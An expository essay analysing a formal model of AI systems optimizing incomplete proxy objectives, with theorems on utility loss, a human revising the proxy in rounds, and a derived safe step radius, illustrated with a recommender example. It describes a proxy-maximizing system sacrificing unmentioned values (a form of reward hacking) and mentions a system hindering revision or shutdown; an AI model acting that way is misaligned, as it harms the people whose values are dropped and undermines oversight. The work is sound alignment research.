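# Step size and the recovery of utility when an incomplete AI objective is revised in rounds

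## Incomplete objectives and the practice of revising them

Many AI systems work by optimization. People give the system an objective, which assigns a score to outcomes, and the system looks for ways to raise the score. The objective rarely covers everything those people care about. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield (2018), in *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment*, compared it to a contract, which usually leaves some contingencies open, and suggested that AI researchers learn from the economists and lawyers who study such contracts. The computer scientist Stuart Russell observed in *Of myths and moonshine* (2014) that when an objective depends on only some of the variables a system can affect, the system will often push the others to extreme values. This makes omissions risky, because one of those other variables may be something people value.

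*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, NeurIPS 2020) formalizes this idea. The paper proves that, under certain conditions, a fixed incomplete objective eventually does harm. It then lets a human replace the objective at regular intervals, and shows that the outcome depends on how much the system changes the world between replacements.

### The model

In this model, a *state* of the world is a list of numbers, one for each *attribute*, a measurable feature of the world that the human values. *True utility*, $U$, scores a state on all of its attributes and rises whenever any of them rises. A *constraint* function $C$, which represents limited resources, also rises with every attribute, and only states with $C \le 0$ are feasible. Once $C$ reaches 0, the system can raise one attribute only by lowering another. Each attribute also has a floor, the lowest value it can take.

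The human can change the world only through the AI system. The system receives a *proxy*, an objective that depends on only some of the attributes. These are the *named* attributes, and the rest are *unmentioned*.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell use the example of a service that recommends content. Its designer cares about ad revenue, engagement quality (such as meaningful interactions), content diversity and community well-being, and true utility is the sum of the four. The squares of the four values can add up to at most 100, a limit that represents users' limited attention and the limited space on a screen. Revenue is easy to measure, well-being is extremely hard to measure, and the other two are in between. The designer includes only revenue and engagement quality in the objective.

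The service begins with a chronological or random ranking, which gives plenty of diversity and well-being. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell give no numbers for this starting point, so suppose that revenue and engagement quality are 1 each and diversity and well-being are 7 each. The squares then add up to 100. Suppose also that every floor is zero, that the proxy is the sum of the two named attributes, and that the system raises both named attributes equally while lowering both unmentioned ones equally.

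| Revenue and engagement quality, each | Diversity and well-being, each | Proxy | True utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7 | 2 | 16 |
| 3 | 6.4 | 6 | 18.8 |
| 5 | 5 | 10 | 20 |
| 7 | 1 | 14 | 16 |
| 7.07 | 0 | 14.14 | 14.14 |

The proxy rises in every row of the table. True utility rises at first, peaks at 20, the highest value any feasible state allows, and then falls below its starting value. A designer who watched only the proxy would not notice this decline. In the last row, each unmentioned attribute loses a full point so that each named one can gain about 0.07.

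### Why a fixed proxy eventually costs utility

Two theorems generalize the table. Under Theorem 1, if a system keeps optimizing a fixed proxy and the state settles, every unmentioned attribute ends at its floor. This happens because, as long as an unmentioned attribute is above its floor, the system can lower it a little, spend the freed resources on a named attribute, and score higher.

That need not be a bad outcome, since the floors might be tolerable. Theorem 2 gives the conditions under which it is as bad as you like. Pick any level of true utility, however low. A system that fully optimizes a fixed proxy will bring true utility down to that level or below, whichever attributes the proxy names and whatever algorithm the system runs, provided that two things hold:

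- For every level of utility, the states that are both feasible and at least that good form a *compact* set.
- At least one unmentioned attribute can fall far enough.

A set in a space of this kind is compact if it includes its own boundary and does not extend to infinity. The first condition therefore means that a large enough change to the world in any direction leads to a state that is either impossible or bad. *Against Proxy Optimization*, Neth's philosophical study of the same model, gives a case where the condition fails. Two attributes, $x$ and $y$, can sum to at most 5, and true utility is $x + 2y$. Each unit of $x$ that the system gives up allows another unit of $y$, which is worth twice as much, no matter how many units it has already traded. A proxy that includes only $y$ therefore does no harm, however hard the system pursues it.

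Neth has two complaints about the theorem, and both seem right. One concerns the floors on the attributes. In another of his examples, true utility is $x + y$, the proxy is $x$ alone, the constraint is $2^x + 2^y \le 20$, and neither attribute can go below zero. If the system starts at $(3, 3)$, it lowers true utility from 6 to about 4.25. If it starts at $(2, 2)$, it ends in the same place, but this is a small gain from 4. The feasible set is compact in both cases. The floor on $y$ limits how much utility the human can lose, and a floor also limits the loss in the recommendation service example, which stops at 14.14 in the table.

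He also objects that compactness excludes any utility function with a worst possible value, although a proxy can plainly go wrong even when losses are limited. He proposes instead to assume that some unmentioned attribute starts above its floor, and that every feasible state with that attribute at its floor is worse than the start. Then, by Theorem 1, optimizing the proxy must eventually leave the human worse off than doing nothing. This result no longer establishes unlimited loss, but it requires much less of the utility function, and even a limited loss is reason enough to worry about the proxy.

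The model also assumes that more of every attribute is always better. In the reviews that NeurIPS published with the paper, an anonymous referee objected that the results depend heavily on this assumption and that a casual reader could miss it. The assumption is restrictive because an attribute like room temperature, where people want a middle value, does not fit the model as it stands.

Data from real recommender systems partly support this account. *Content Depth Matters in Short-Video Recommendation* (2026) compares 13 systems on engagement and on a new measure of the depth of the videos they recommend. The systems do well on engagement, but the depth of their recommendations stays close to that of a random selection, so optimizing for engagement did not also improve depth. Theorem 1 predicts that depth would instead fall to its minimum, which is below the random level.

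Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues (2026) show in *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment* that a proxy naming every attribute can still fail if it has the wrong exchange rates between them. They consider the states from which no attribute can rise unless another falls. If the set of feasible states is bounded, then for each of these states, even the worst for the human, some all-attribute proxy will steer towards it. If the recommendation service's proxy names all four attributes but weights revenue a hundred times as heavily as each of the others, the proxy's best state has revenue just under 10 and the others at about 0.1. The true utility is then about 10.3, which is worse than the 14.14 from leaving two attributes out. Cross and colleagues prove only that such proxies exist and do not estimate how likely training is to produce one.

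### The revision loop

If the proxy will always be wrong somewhere, one option is to limit the capabilities of the system that optimizes it. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) shows, in a different formalism, that a sufficiently capable agent maximizing the proxy brings about catastrophe unless people convey an astronomical amount of information about what they want. If the agent's capabilities are limited enough, however, even a modest amount of information allows some proxy that the agent can maximize to improve on the present.

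Revision limits how long the system pursues any one proxy, without changing the system's capabilities. In Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's loop, the human looks at the path the state has taken so far and then sends the system either a proxy or the signal OFF. If the signal is OFF, the state stops changing. Otherwise, the system changes the state to raise the proxy for a fixed interval, and then the human looks again. Each inspection counts as a *revision*, even when the human keeps the same proxy.

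The cap on the number of named attributes applies in every round, so no single proxy can name everything, but different rounds can name different attributes. If the designer of the recommendation service found revenue and engagement quality at 7 and the other two attributes at 1, the next proxy could name diversity and well-being, and the system would start moving resources back to them. If the human sends the same proxy every time, the loop is the same as the fixed-proxy case, and Theorem 2 applies. Revision also assumes that the system does nothing to hinder the human from changing the proxy or switching the system off.

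### Which attributes to name

To choose a proxy for the next interval, the human needs to know which attributes matter most in the current state, given what they cost. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell call this the *sensitivity* of an attribute. It is the attribute's marginal utility divided by its marginal cost, or in symbols

$$\text{sensitivity of attribute } i = \frac{\partial U / \partial s_i}{\partial C / \partial s_i},$$

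where $s_i$ is the value of attribute $i$. In plainer terms, it is how much true utility the human gets per unit of constraint spent on that attribute.

In the recommendation service, every attribute has a marginal utility of 1 because true utility is a plain sum. The marginal cost of an attribute is twice its value because the constraint adds up squares. At the start, revenue is 1 and has a sensitivity of 1/2, while diversity is 7 and has a sensitivity of 1/14. A small amount of the constraint therefore adds seven times as much utility when used for revenue as when used for diversity. Raising revenue from 1 to 1.1 uses 0.21 of the constraint, which the system can free by cutting diversity from 7 to about 6.985. The human gains 0.1 in utility from revenue and loses about 0.015 from diversity.

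The designer's proxy was therefore a good choice at the start. It stopped being good when all four attributes reached 5 and their sensitivities met at 1/10. Past that point the unmentioned attributes were more valuable, and the system kept reducing them. This pattern, in which an attribute matters less as it grows, also yields a sufficient condition for the compactness in Theorem 2. Compactness follows if no sensitivity rises as its attribute grows, each sensitivity tends to zero, $U$ and $C$ are sums of separate terms for each attribute, and marginal costs never drop below some fixed positive number.

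The rule for revision is to name the attributes with the highest sensitivities at the current state, which guarantees a gain as long as the state does not move too far and the system does not waste resources. Another of the NeurIPS referees objected that working out the sensitivities requires knowing $U$ and $C$, and that a human who knew $U$ could give it to the system and skip the proxy. A partial answer is that the human needs only a ranking of the attributes at the present state, which is much less than the whole function. But people often do not know which attributes they would miss, and they cannot rank attributes they have not thought of.

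Neth describes a less demanding version, in which the human does not need to measure any sensitivity. The human gives the system the best proxy available, watches only whether things are getting better or worse overall, stops the system when they get worse, and then tries to build a better proxy. This does not guarantee a gain, because true utility may start to fall at once, but the human at least stops the system before the damage grows.

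### Speed, interval and step

Advice to "take small steps" could mean running a slow system, checking on it often, or letting it change little between checks. The *speed* $v$ is the maximum distance the state can move per unit of time, counting all attributes together. The *interval* $t$ is the time between revisions. The *step* $h$ is the maximum distance the state can move in one interval, so $h = v \times t$. The actual change may be smaller than $h$, because a system can move below its top speed or take a path that bends.

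If the recommendation service moves at a speed of 1 per week along the path in the table, true utility peaks after about 6.4 weeks and is back down to 16 after about 12.9. A designer who revises the proxy every six weeks does so just before the peak, while one who revises it every thirteen weeks finds the service slightly worse than it was at the start. If the speed doubles, the peak comes after 3.2 weeks, and the six-week schedule becomes a bad one because most of the gain has gone by the time of the review.

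For this reason the condition that Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell put on revision concerns the product of speed and interval. Neither number settles anything alone. A fast system under constant review and a slow one under occasional review can have the same step. (For language models, where nobody can list the attributes of a state, researchers usually measure the distance between the model's old and new behaviour instead.)

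A contributor to the Alignment Newsletter, a digest of research in the field, found it interesting that the frequency of revision matters in this model even when every movement can be reversed. The table shows why. The designer can always send the service back from 7 and 1 to 5 and 5, but until the next revision the system keeps moving in the wrong direction and users live with the result. At each revision, the designer needs to know how far the state can safely move before the next one.

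## Why small steps guarantee a gain

Revising the proxy at regular intervals does not guarantee a gain. In Proposition 3, Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell suppose that the human knows nothing about the system except that it will raise the proxy, and wants the plan with the best worst-case outcome. That plan is to send OFF before the system acts, for a gain of zero.

The proof describes a system that raises one named attribute at a tiny rate $\varepsilon$ while lowering an unmentioned attribute at the rate $1/\varepsilon$. The proxy goes up, so the system is doing what the human asked. No matter how soon the human checks again, true utility will already have fallen if $\varepsilon$ is small enough. In the recommendation service, this would mean wiping out content diversity for a negligible increase in ad revenue.

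A speed limit does not solve the problem, even though the rate $1/\varepsilon$ suggests that speed is the cause. Suppose the service can move at most 0.1 per week and the designer reviews it every week. Each week the system adds 0.001 to revenue and takes 0.09 from diversity. After a year, true utility has dropped from 16 to about 11.4, although no single step was large. Adding diversity to the next proxy would not help much, because the system could then reduce well-being instead. Slowness gives the designer time to notice the losses and switch the system off, but it does not make true utility rise.

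### Ruling out waste

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell therefore add an assumption about the system, which they call efficiency. Let $s^0$ be the state in which the system receives its proxy. A feasible state $s$ is *efficiently reachable* from $s^0$ if there is no other feasible state that

- scores at least as high on the proxy, and
- leaves every attribute at least as close to its value in $s^0$, with at least one attribute strictly closer.

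An efficient system moves only to states of this kind. If the recommendation service cut diversity from 7 to 6.9 to raise revenue from 1 to 1.1, it would not be efficient, because a cut to about 6.985 is enough.

Two facts follow from the definition. An efficient system never raises an unmentioned attribute, because it could return that attribute to its original value without lowering the proxy. It also never leaves more slack in the constraint than there was at the start, so $C(s) \ge C(s^0)$. If $C$ had fallen, some attribute must have fallen too, and the system could have partly restored it without breaking the constraint or lowering the proxy.

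This is odd to expect of an optimizer, because it concerns attributes that nobody has told the system about. The expectation is partly reasonable, since the system can use freed resources to increase the named attributes. But if two routes lead to the same proxy score and only one spares diversity, the system has no reason to prefer it. The paper's other remedy, holding the unmentioned attributes fixed, faces a similar difficulty, which Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell acknowledge in that case.

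### The proof of Theorem 3

Theorem 3 specifies which proxy to give an efficient system. The human names a set of attributes, each strictly more sensitive in the current state than every unmentioned one. The proxy scores a state by its true utility with the unmentioned attributes frozen at their present values. The theorem guarantees that, within some neighbourhood of the current state, every efficiently reachable state with a higher proxy value than the current one also has higher true utility.

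The argument tracks how much of the constraint the system uses on each attribute. Let $\sigma_i$ be the sensitivity of attribute $i$ at the start, and let $x_i$ be the change in that attribute multiplied by its marginal cost at the start. To a first approximation, $x_i$ is the amount of the constraint used on attribute $i$, and it is negative if the system takes resources away from that attribute. Let $d$ be the largest change in any single attribute.

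Because there is a strict gap in sensitivity, a dividing value $\alpha$ and a margin $m > 0$ exist such that

$$\sigma_j > \alpha + 2m \ \text{ for named attributes}, \qquad \sigma_k < \alpha - 2m \ \text{ for unmentioned ones.}$$

The paper uses $\delta$ for both the margin and the time between revisions. These quantities are unrelated, so it is clearer to write $m$ for the margin and $t$ for the time. The paper also considers only states close enough to the start that a margin of at least $m$ remains.

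The next line concerns the budget. An efficient system spends what it frees, and expanding $C$ to first order turns this into

$$\sum_{\text{named}} x_j + \sum_{\text{unmentioned}} x_k \ \ge\ -A_1 d^2,$$

where $A_1$ is a constant that bounds the error of the approximation. Expanding $U$ in the same way gives the change in true utility:

$$U(s) - U(s^0) \ \ge\ \sum_{\text{named}} \sigma_j x_j + \sum_{\text{unmentioned}} \sigma_k x_k - A_2 d^2.$$

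Each unit of constraint spent on a named attribute brings the human at least $\alpha + m$. Each unit taken from an unmentioned attribute costs at most $\alpha - m$, which is a positive number because sensitivities are positive. The human therefore gains at least $2m$ on every unit that moves across. With $X$ for the total spent on named attributes, the two lines combine to

$$U(s) - U(s^0) \ \ge\ 2mX - \big(A_1(\alpha - m) + A_2\big)d^2.$$

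If the named attributes only rise, $X$ is at least proportional to $d$ over short distances. As the distance moved gets smaller, the gain then shrinks in proportion to it, while the error shrinks with its square, so the gain is larger than the error over a short enough distance.

In the recommendation service example, the error term is much smaller than the linear term and shrinks faster as the steps get smaller. At the starting state, the sensitivities are 1/2 for the named attributes and 1/14 for the unmentioned ones, so we can take $\alpha = 2/7$ and $m = 0.1$. If both named attributes rise by 0.1, the linear term is 0.08 and the error term is about 0.007. If they rise by only 0.01, the linear term falls to 0.008 and the error term to less than 0.0001. The bound is also cautious, since the actual gain from the larger step is about 0.17.

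### When a named attribute falls

One line of the proof does not hold as printed. To get a lower bound, Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell replace each $\sigma_j$ with the smaller number $\alpha + m$, which requires every $x_j to be positive or zero. If a named attribute falls, its $x_j$ is negative, and replacing its $\sigma_j$ makes the sum larger, not smaller. *Avoiding the Midas Touch* (2020), an earlier version of the proofs, has the same step with a strict inequality.

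An efficient system can lower a named attribute. Suppose the service starts at 1 for revenue, 3 for engagement quality and about 6.71 for each of the other two attributes. Revenue has a sensitivity of 1/2 and quality only 1/6, so the system can raise the proxy by cutting quality to about 2.965 and raising revenue to 1.1. No state closer to the start scores as high on the proxy, so the move is efficient. The human also gains about 0.065 in utility.

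A trade in the other direction can lower true utility. Suppose the system cuts revenue to 0.9, raises quality to 3.11, and covers the rest of the cost by lowering diversity and well-being to about 6.69 each. The proxy rises by 0.01 and the system wastes no resources, but true utility falls by about 0.026. This move is not efficient, because leaving revenue at 1 and raising quality only to about 3.08 uses the same resources, scores higher on the proxy, and keeps both attributes closer to where they began. If it were efficient, it would show how Theorem 3 could fail. The formal definition of efficiency is therefore stricter than the paper's informal description, in which the system simply moves resources from unmentioned attributes to named ones.

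This exclusion is enough to repair the theorem. Take any efficient state $s$ in which some named attributes have fallen. Put those attributes back to their starting values, and pay for this by scaling back the named attributes that rose, until the total constraint used is the same as before. Call the result $s'$. Every attribute in $s'$ is at least as close to its starting value as it was in $s$, and some are closer, so efficiency implies that $s'$ has a lower proxy than $s$. (Otherwise the system would not have been allowed to go to $s$.)

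No named attribute is lower in $s'$ than at the start, so the printed inequality holds and true utility is at least as high as it was at the start. Moving from $s'$ to $s$ changes only named attributes and raises the proxy. If true utility is a sum of separate terms, one for each attribute, it rises by the same amount as the proxy, so $s$ is better than the start.

If the attributes interact, a small discrepancy arises because the proxy still scores the named attributes as though the unmentioned ones had not moved. This discrepancy is at most proportional to the fall in the unmentioned attributes multiplied by the distance moved. The gain at $s'$ is at least proportional to the fall alone, so it exceeds the discrepancy when the distance is short enough. If no unmentioned attribute has moved, true utility and the proxy agree exactly. Theorem 3 is therefore correct, although interactions can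 make its neighbourhood smaller than the printed proof suggests.

### Speed multiplied by interval

Proposition 4 connects the distance in Theorem 3 to the time between revisions, which the human controls. Before the human returns, the state can move at most one step, $h = v \times t$. If every state within that distance lies inside the neighbourhood from Theorem 3, the human is better off at the next revision than at the last one. The human then recalculates the sensitivities, names the attributes that are now at the top, and repeats. The condition is that $h$ must not exceed the safe radius $r$ at any revision.

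Each gain is measured from the previous revision. True utility may rise and then fall a little before the human returns, as long as it stays above its level at the start of the interval. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also point out that they guarantee a gain but not its size, which could be very small.

Neither efficiency nor a limit on step size guarantees a gain on its own. The path that took the recommendation service from a true utility of 16 to 14.14 is efficient throughout, because the system spends every unit it frees on something the proxy includes. If the service covers that whole path between two revisions, the designer ends up worse off, even after naming the right attributes at the start.

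When the sensitivity gap is wide, though, the system can waste some of what it takes and still leave the human better off. At the recommendation service's starting state, the human's utility is seven times as sensitive to revenue as to diversity. If the system wasted half of what it took from diversity, the human's gain from revenue over a short step would still be about three and a half times the loss from diversity. Less waste is tolerable as the two sensitivities get closer, and when they are equal, any waste leaves the human worse off.

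### How much each premise matters

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell assume that $U$ and $C$ are twice continuously differentiable, that $U$ is concave (its graph never bends upwards), and that $C$ is convex (its graph never bends downwards). The proof needs some smoothness so that the errors shrink with the square of the distance. If utility can drop suddenly, even a very short step can cause a large loss. Marginal costs must also be positive, because otherwise sensitivity has no finite value. In the recommendation service, an attribute at exactly zero doesn't meet this condition, because its marginal cost is also zero.

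The guarantee does not require concavity or convexity. The printed proof never uses convexity, and it uses concavity only in one line, which the final bound does not need. The repair above uses neither, so any smooth problem has some neighbourhood in which the guarantee holds.

What the two shape assumptions do is make the guarantee reach further. For a concave $U$ and a convex $C$, one can measure sensitivities and costs at the new state instead of the old one, and the inequalities then hold exactly:

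$$U(s) - U(s^0) \ \ge\ \sum_i \sigma_i x_i \qquad \text{and} \qquad \sum_i x_i \ \ge\ 0.$$

Under the shape assumptions, there is no error term to overcome, so the human gains at every efficient state, however far away, where no named attribute has fallen and the named attributes are still more sensitive than the unmentioned ones. On the recommendation service's path, this includes every state up to the point where all four attributes reach 5. Without the shape assumptions, the guarantee may stop holding much sooner.

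The need for a strict gap in sensitivity can limit how many attributes the human names. Suppose the human can name at most two attributes, and the second and third in the ranking are tied. Naming the top two would leave the third unprotected, but the human can instead name only the first. Naming only the attributes above a gap works whenever there is a gap somewhere among the top $J^{\max}+1$ attributes, where $J^{\max}$ is the most the human can name at once.

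When there is no such gap, the loop stalls, possibly short of the best state. Suppose the service has revenue, quality and diversity at 4 each and well-being at about 7.21. True utility is about 19.2, and moving resources out of well-being could bring it to 20. But the top three attributes are tied, and the designer can name only two of them. If the designer names revenue and quality, the system might raise revenue to 4.5 by cutting diversity to about 3.43 and leave well-being alone, which is efficient and loses about 0.07. The designer might well be luckier than this, but there is no guarantee. (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell show that revision does reach an optimum if the system also holds the unmentioned attributes fixed.)

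According to the paper, the process can continue with guaranteed improvement until the top sensitivities are equal, provided that the interval between revisions is short enough for the system's speed. In a case like the recommendation service, no fixed interval is short enough all the way to that point. As the service improves and approaches a stall, the sensitivities draw together, which shrinks the margin $m$ and the distance over which the guarantee holds. At some point before the sensitivities are equal, the human has to revise more often, slow the system down or switch it off.

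In his doctoral thesis, *The Principal–Agent Alignment Problem in Artificial Intelligence*, Hadfield-Menell (2021) was suitably modest in later describing the result as a set of conditions for "local incentive alignment".

### The reviewers' objections

The most damaging objection in the NeurIPS reviews of Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell is one reviewer's: finding the sensitivities requires knowing the true utility function. The reply was that a ranking of the attributes would be enough, but Theorem 3 as stated requires more. Its proxy has exactly the same trade-offs among the named attributes as the human's own utility function, so the human also needs to know how much of one attribute is worth giving up for another.

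A mistake in those rates can undo the guarantee. If the proxy weighted engagement quality four times as heavily as revenue, the harmful trade that cut revenue to 0.9 would become efficient, because quality would be the better use of resources under the proxy. The danger that Cross and colleagues identified in proxies that name every attribute but weigh them wrongly therefore also applies to the attributes that an incomplete proxy names.

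The best reply is to name a single attribute. Any proxy that rises with that attribute then produces the same efficient behaviour, so exchange rates stop mattering, and the human only needs to identify the attribute on which more resources would do the most good. A designer could plausibly do this some of the time. The drawback is that each round improves only one thing, and the human still has to choose it correctly. If an attribute nobody has thought of is more sensitive, the system may draw on it, and the human loses. The reviewer did not think the authors' response had resolved these concerns and left the evaluation unchanged.

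Another reviewer found the mathematics familiar from gradient ascent, the standard method of increasing a function by taking small steps in the direction of steepest increase. The reviewer took Theorem 3 and Proposition 4 to mean roughly that a small enough step increases the function even if it uses only the largest components of the gradient. This is a fair description of why the proof works, but there are two differences that matter to anyone who wants to use the result.

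In Theorem 3, the human chooses only what the proxy includes, not the direction of the step as in gradient ascent. The system may move to any nearby efficient state that raises the proxy, and the guarantee of a gain holds even if it moves to the one that is worst for the human.

Ranking attributes by sensitivity, the utility gained per unit of constraint, can also give a different order from ranking them by their components in the gradient of utility. Suppose a unit of moderation quality adds 2 to utility and uses 10 units of constraint, while a unit of revenue adds 1 and uses 1. Moderation has the larger component in the gradient, but revenue has the higher sensitivity. If the designer names moderation, each extra unit reduces revenue by ten units, and the human's utility falls by 8. If the designer names revenue, each extra unit reduces moderation by a tenth of a unit, and the human's utility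 rises by 0.8.

The same reviewer thought the paper's results came down to fairly simple intuitions, was torn over whether that was a strength or a weakness, and wanted a plainer presentation with linear utility and a convex constraint. The recommendation example has exactly that form. The area chair who recommended accepting Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell saw value in papers that formalize accepted lore, which seems about right for this result. Most engineers would already expect frequent small corrections to be safer than rare large ones, but fewer would have guessed that the claim fails without an assumption about waste.

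Another reviewer doubted that a fixed list of numbers feeding into a single score could represent human preferences, since people's aims are often qualitative or only partly ordered. If two attributes are truly incomparable, there is no fact about which is more sensitive, so the rule for choosing a proxy cannot be applied. Preferences that change over time are less of a problem. Theorem 3 requires $U$ to stay the same only within each interval, so the human can rank the attributes afresh at each revision. However, we could no longer claim that the gains add up, because the human would be measuring each one by a different standard.

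The model also assumes that only the system changes the world. The reviewer who raised the problem of knowledge made this point against holding unmentioned attributes fixed, giving the example of a growing tree that the system would have to keep cutting back. The same problem applies to revision. If community well-being is declining for reasons unrelated to the recommendation service, true utility can fall between revisions even though every trade the system makes is good. The human would then have to compare the outcome with what would have happened without the system's actions, which is much harder to observe than a rise or fall in utility.

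The same reviewer also disputed a claim that the paper had found a setting in which interaction is necessary, since the theorems show only that it is sufficient. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's published abstract instead calls some interactivity "desirable", which is weaker but correct. A system could deliver gains without any revision if it held every unmentioned attribute fixed or, in the model of *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, if its capabilities were tightly limited.

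Theorem 2 implies that, where its conditions hold, something has to stop the system or change the proxy before optimization goes too far. A timer that shut the system down after one short interval would be enough, and the human would keep whatever the system had gained by then. The step-size condition is not necessary for a gain. A step longer than the safe radius can still leave the human better off, because the radius is set for the worst efficient move and the system may well make a better one.

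## How large a safe step is

Theorem 3 guarantees that some neighbourhood of the current state is safe, and Proposition 4 requires the step to fit inside it. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell do not calculate the neighbourhood's size, but the last line of their proof contains nearly everything needed to do so.

### A formula for the radius

That last line is

$$U(s) - U(s^0) \ \ge\ 2mX - \big(A_1(\alpha - m) + A_2\big)d^2.$$

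As before, $X$ is the constraint spent on named attributes, $d$ is the largest change in any one attribute, $m$ is the margin around $\alpha$, and $A_1$ and $A_2$ bound the errors from the curvature of $C$ and $U$. To get a distance from this, we need to know how small $X$ can be for a given $d$.

Let $c$ be the lowest marginal cost of any attribute at the start, and suppose for now that no named attribute falls. If the attribute that changed most is a named one, it rose by $d$, which cost about $cd$ or more. If it is an unmentioned one, its fall freed about $cd$ or more, and an efficient system spends what it frees. Allowing for the error in the budget, $X$ is at least $cd - A_1 d^2$ in both cases, and therefore

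$$U(s) - U(s^0) \ \ge\ 2mc\,d - \big(A_1(\alpha + m) + A_2\big)d^2.$$

The right-hand side is positive when $d$ is less than $2mc$ divided by the bracket.

This is more cautious than it needs to be. The proof uses less than half of the gap in sensitivity and keeps the rest in reserve, because sensitivities change as the state moves. But the expansion measures every sensitivity at the start, and $A_1$ and $A_2$ already cover the change. We can therefore use the whole gap. Let $\sigma$ be the lowest sensitivity among the named attributes, and let $g$ be the difference between $\sigma$ and the highest sensitivity among the unmentioned ones. The same steps then give

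$$r_0 = \frac{g\,c}{A_2 + \sigma A_1}.$$

The true safe radius $r$ is at least $r_0$. Doubling the gap while holding the other quantities fixed doubles $r_0$, and doubling both curvature bounds halves it. The factor $\sigma$ in front of $A_1$ converts units of constraint into units of utility, so the two kinds of curvature can be added.

The formula holds under three conditions:

- The gap $g$ is greater than zero.
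- Every attribute has a marginal cost of at least $c$ at the start, with $c$ greater than zero.
- The second derivatives of $U$ and $C$ stay within known bounds over the whole region the state might enter.

The last condition is the hardest to meet. The smoothness assumed in Theorem 3 ensures that bounds exist on any closed region of limited size, but does not give their values. If a function is a sum of separate terms for $n$ attributes, and no second derivative exceeds $M$ in absolute value, then $nM/2$ can serve as $A_1$ or $A_2$. The designer also has to choose the region before finding the bounds. If $r_0$ extends past the edge of that region, the guarantee holds only up to the edge.

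If the state moves a total distance $h$, no single attribute can change by more than $h$, so every step shorter than $r_0$ is safe. The formula still holds when some named attributes fall, if true utility is a sum of separate terms. Interactions between attributes can reduce the radius.

The gain guaranteed by the inequality is largest when the step length $d$ is half of $r_0$, where it equals $gcr_0/4$. A step of length $r_0$ has no guaranteed gain, so a designer who knew the radius would do better to stay some way inside it.

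### One step with two attributes

A small example, not taken from the paper, can be checked by hand. Let true utility be $x + y$, with $x^2 + y^2 \le 100$ and a floor of zero for both attributes. The state starts at $(6, 8)$, and the designer can name one attribute. The sensitivities are 1/12 for $x$ and 1/16 for $y$, so the designer names $x$.

An efficient system can move only along the circular boundary. True utility rises from 14 at $(6, 8)$ to a peak of 14.142 at $x = 7.07$, returns to 14 at $x = 8$, and falls to 10 at $x = 10$, where $y = 0$. The arc from $(6, 8)$ to $(8, 6)$ is about 2.84 long, so a single step of that length leaves utility unchanged, and any longer step reduces it. The best single step is half as long and ends at the peak.

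In the formula, $g$ is 1/48, $c$ is 12 and $\sigma$ is 1/12. Utility is linear, so $A_2$ is zero. The second derivatives of the constraint are both 2, so $A_1$ is 2. This gives $r_0 = 1.5$, a little over half of the true limit. At half of $r_0$, the formula guarantees a gain of 0.094 and the actual gain is 0.128.

The limit depends heavily on where the step begins:

| Start | Gap in sensitivity | $r_0$ | Break-even step | Largest possible gain |
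|---|---|---|---|---|
| (4, 9.17) | 0.0705 | 2.25 | 7.48 | 0.98 |
| (6, 8) | 0.0208 | 1.50 | 2.84 | 0.14 |
| (6.5, 7.60) | 0.0111 | 0.94 | 1.56 | 0.04 |
| (7, 7.14) | 0.0014 | 0.14 | 0.20 | 0.0007 |

As the two sensitivities approach each other, the safe radius shrinks to zero. Suppose the state moves at a speed of 1 per week. The designer has almost three weeks at $(6, 8)$ before the service is worse off than when it started, but only about a day and a half at $(7, 7.14)$. Although the attribute to name is the same in both states, a review every two weeks would yield a gain of 0.12 from the first and a loss of 0.25 from the second.

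The possible gain shrinks faster than the radius, so extra reviews near the optimum bring improvements that hardly matter, and switching the system off will often be sensible.

Naming both attributes would not remove the limit on safe step size if the proxy had the wrong exchange rate between them. Suppose the proxy is $2x + y$. Starting from $(6, 8)$, the system moves along the same arc, passes the same break-even point, and stops at about $(8.94, 4.47)$. True utility there is 13.4, which is better than 10 but still worse than at the start. Cross and colleagues study what happens when proxies of this kind are optimized with unlimited power. A limit on step size can prevent the loss here because optimizing the proxy happens to raise true utility at first.

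### How cautious the formula is

With more attributes, $r_0$ can be far smaller than it needs to be. The recommendation service usually starts with revenue and engagement quality at 1 and diversity and well-being at 7. The gap is 3/7, the lowest marginal cost is 2, the lowest named sensitivity is 1/2 and $A_1$ is 4, so $r_0$ is only about 0.43. The service could safely move about twenty times as far. $r_0$ is this small because the formula allows for all four attributes changing by the full distance $d$ at once, and it values every change at the lowest marginal cost, which here belongs to the two attributes that start at 1.

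When true utility is a plain sum and the constraint is a sum of squares, as in both of these examples, we can find the radius exactly. Take the largest named value and the smallest unmentioned value. The nearest efficient state at which utility is no higher than it was at the start is the one where those two attributes have swapped values. The safe radius is therefore

$$r = \sqrt{2}\,\big(\text{smallest unmentioned value} - \text{largest named value}\big).$$

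For the recommendation service this is $6\sqrt{2}$, or about 8.5. When both named attributes rose together, the system returned to its starting utility after moving a distance of 12.9. If it instead raises only revenue and cuts only diversity, it returns to that utility after 9.1 along the boundary, or 8.5 in a straight line. The limit has to be the shorter distance because the designer does not know which route the system will take.

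In his thesis, Hadfield-Menell also suggests picturing the neighbourhood as the region in which the most sensitive attributes remain the same. Staying within this region is safe when $U$ is concave and $C$ is convex, and it requires no bounds on curvature. The rule can be strict, however. In the two-attribute example, the ranking changes at 7.07, halfway to the break-even point. A system that stops between the two has gone further than it should have, but the human is still better off than at the last revision.

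### When nothing curves

If $U$ and $C$ are both linear, then $A_1$ and $A_2$ are zero, and so is the formula's denominator. Sensitivities are the same in every state, so a trade that is worth making once is still worth making when repeated.

Neth's example of a harmless proxy, with true utility $x + 2y$ and $x + y$ at most 5, is a case of this. The sensitivity is 2 for $y$ and 1 for $x$ in every state. If the designer names $y$ and the system starts at $(4, 1)$ with floors of zero, utility rises steadily from 6 to 10 as $x$ falls to its floor. A lower floor on $x$ would allow a larger gain.

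Linearity does not help a designer who puts the wrong attribute in the proxy. If the proxy in Neth's example included only $x$, each unit moved would reduce the human's utility by one unit, starting with the first. A short step would make the loss smaller but would still not produce a gain.

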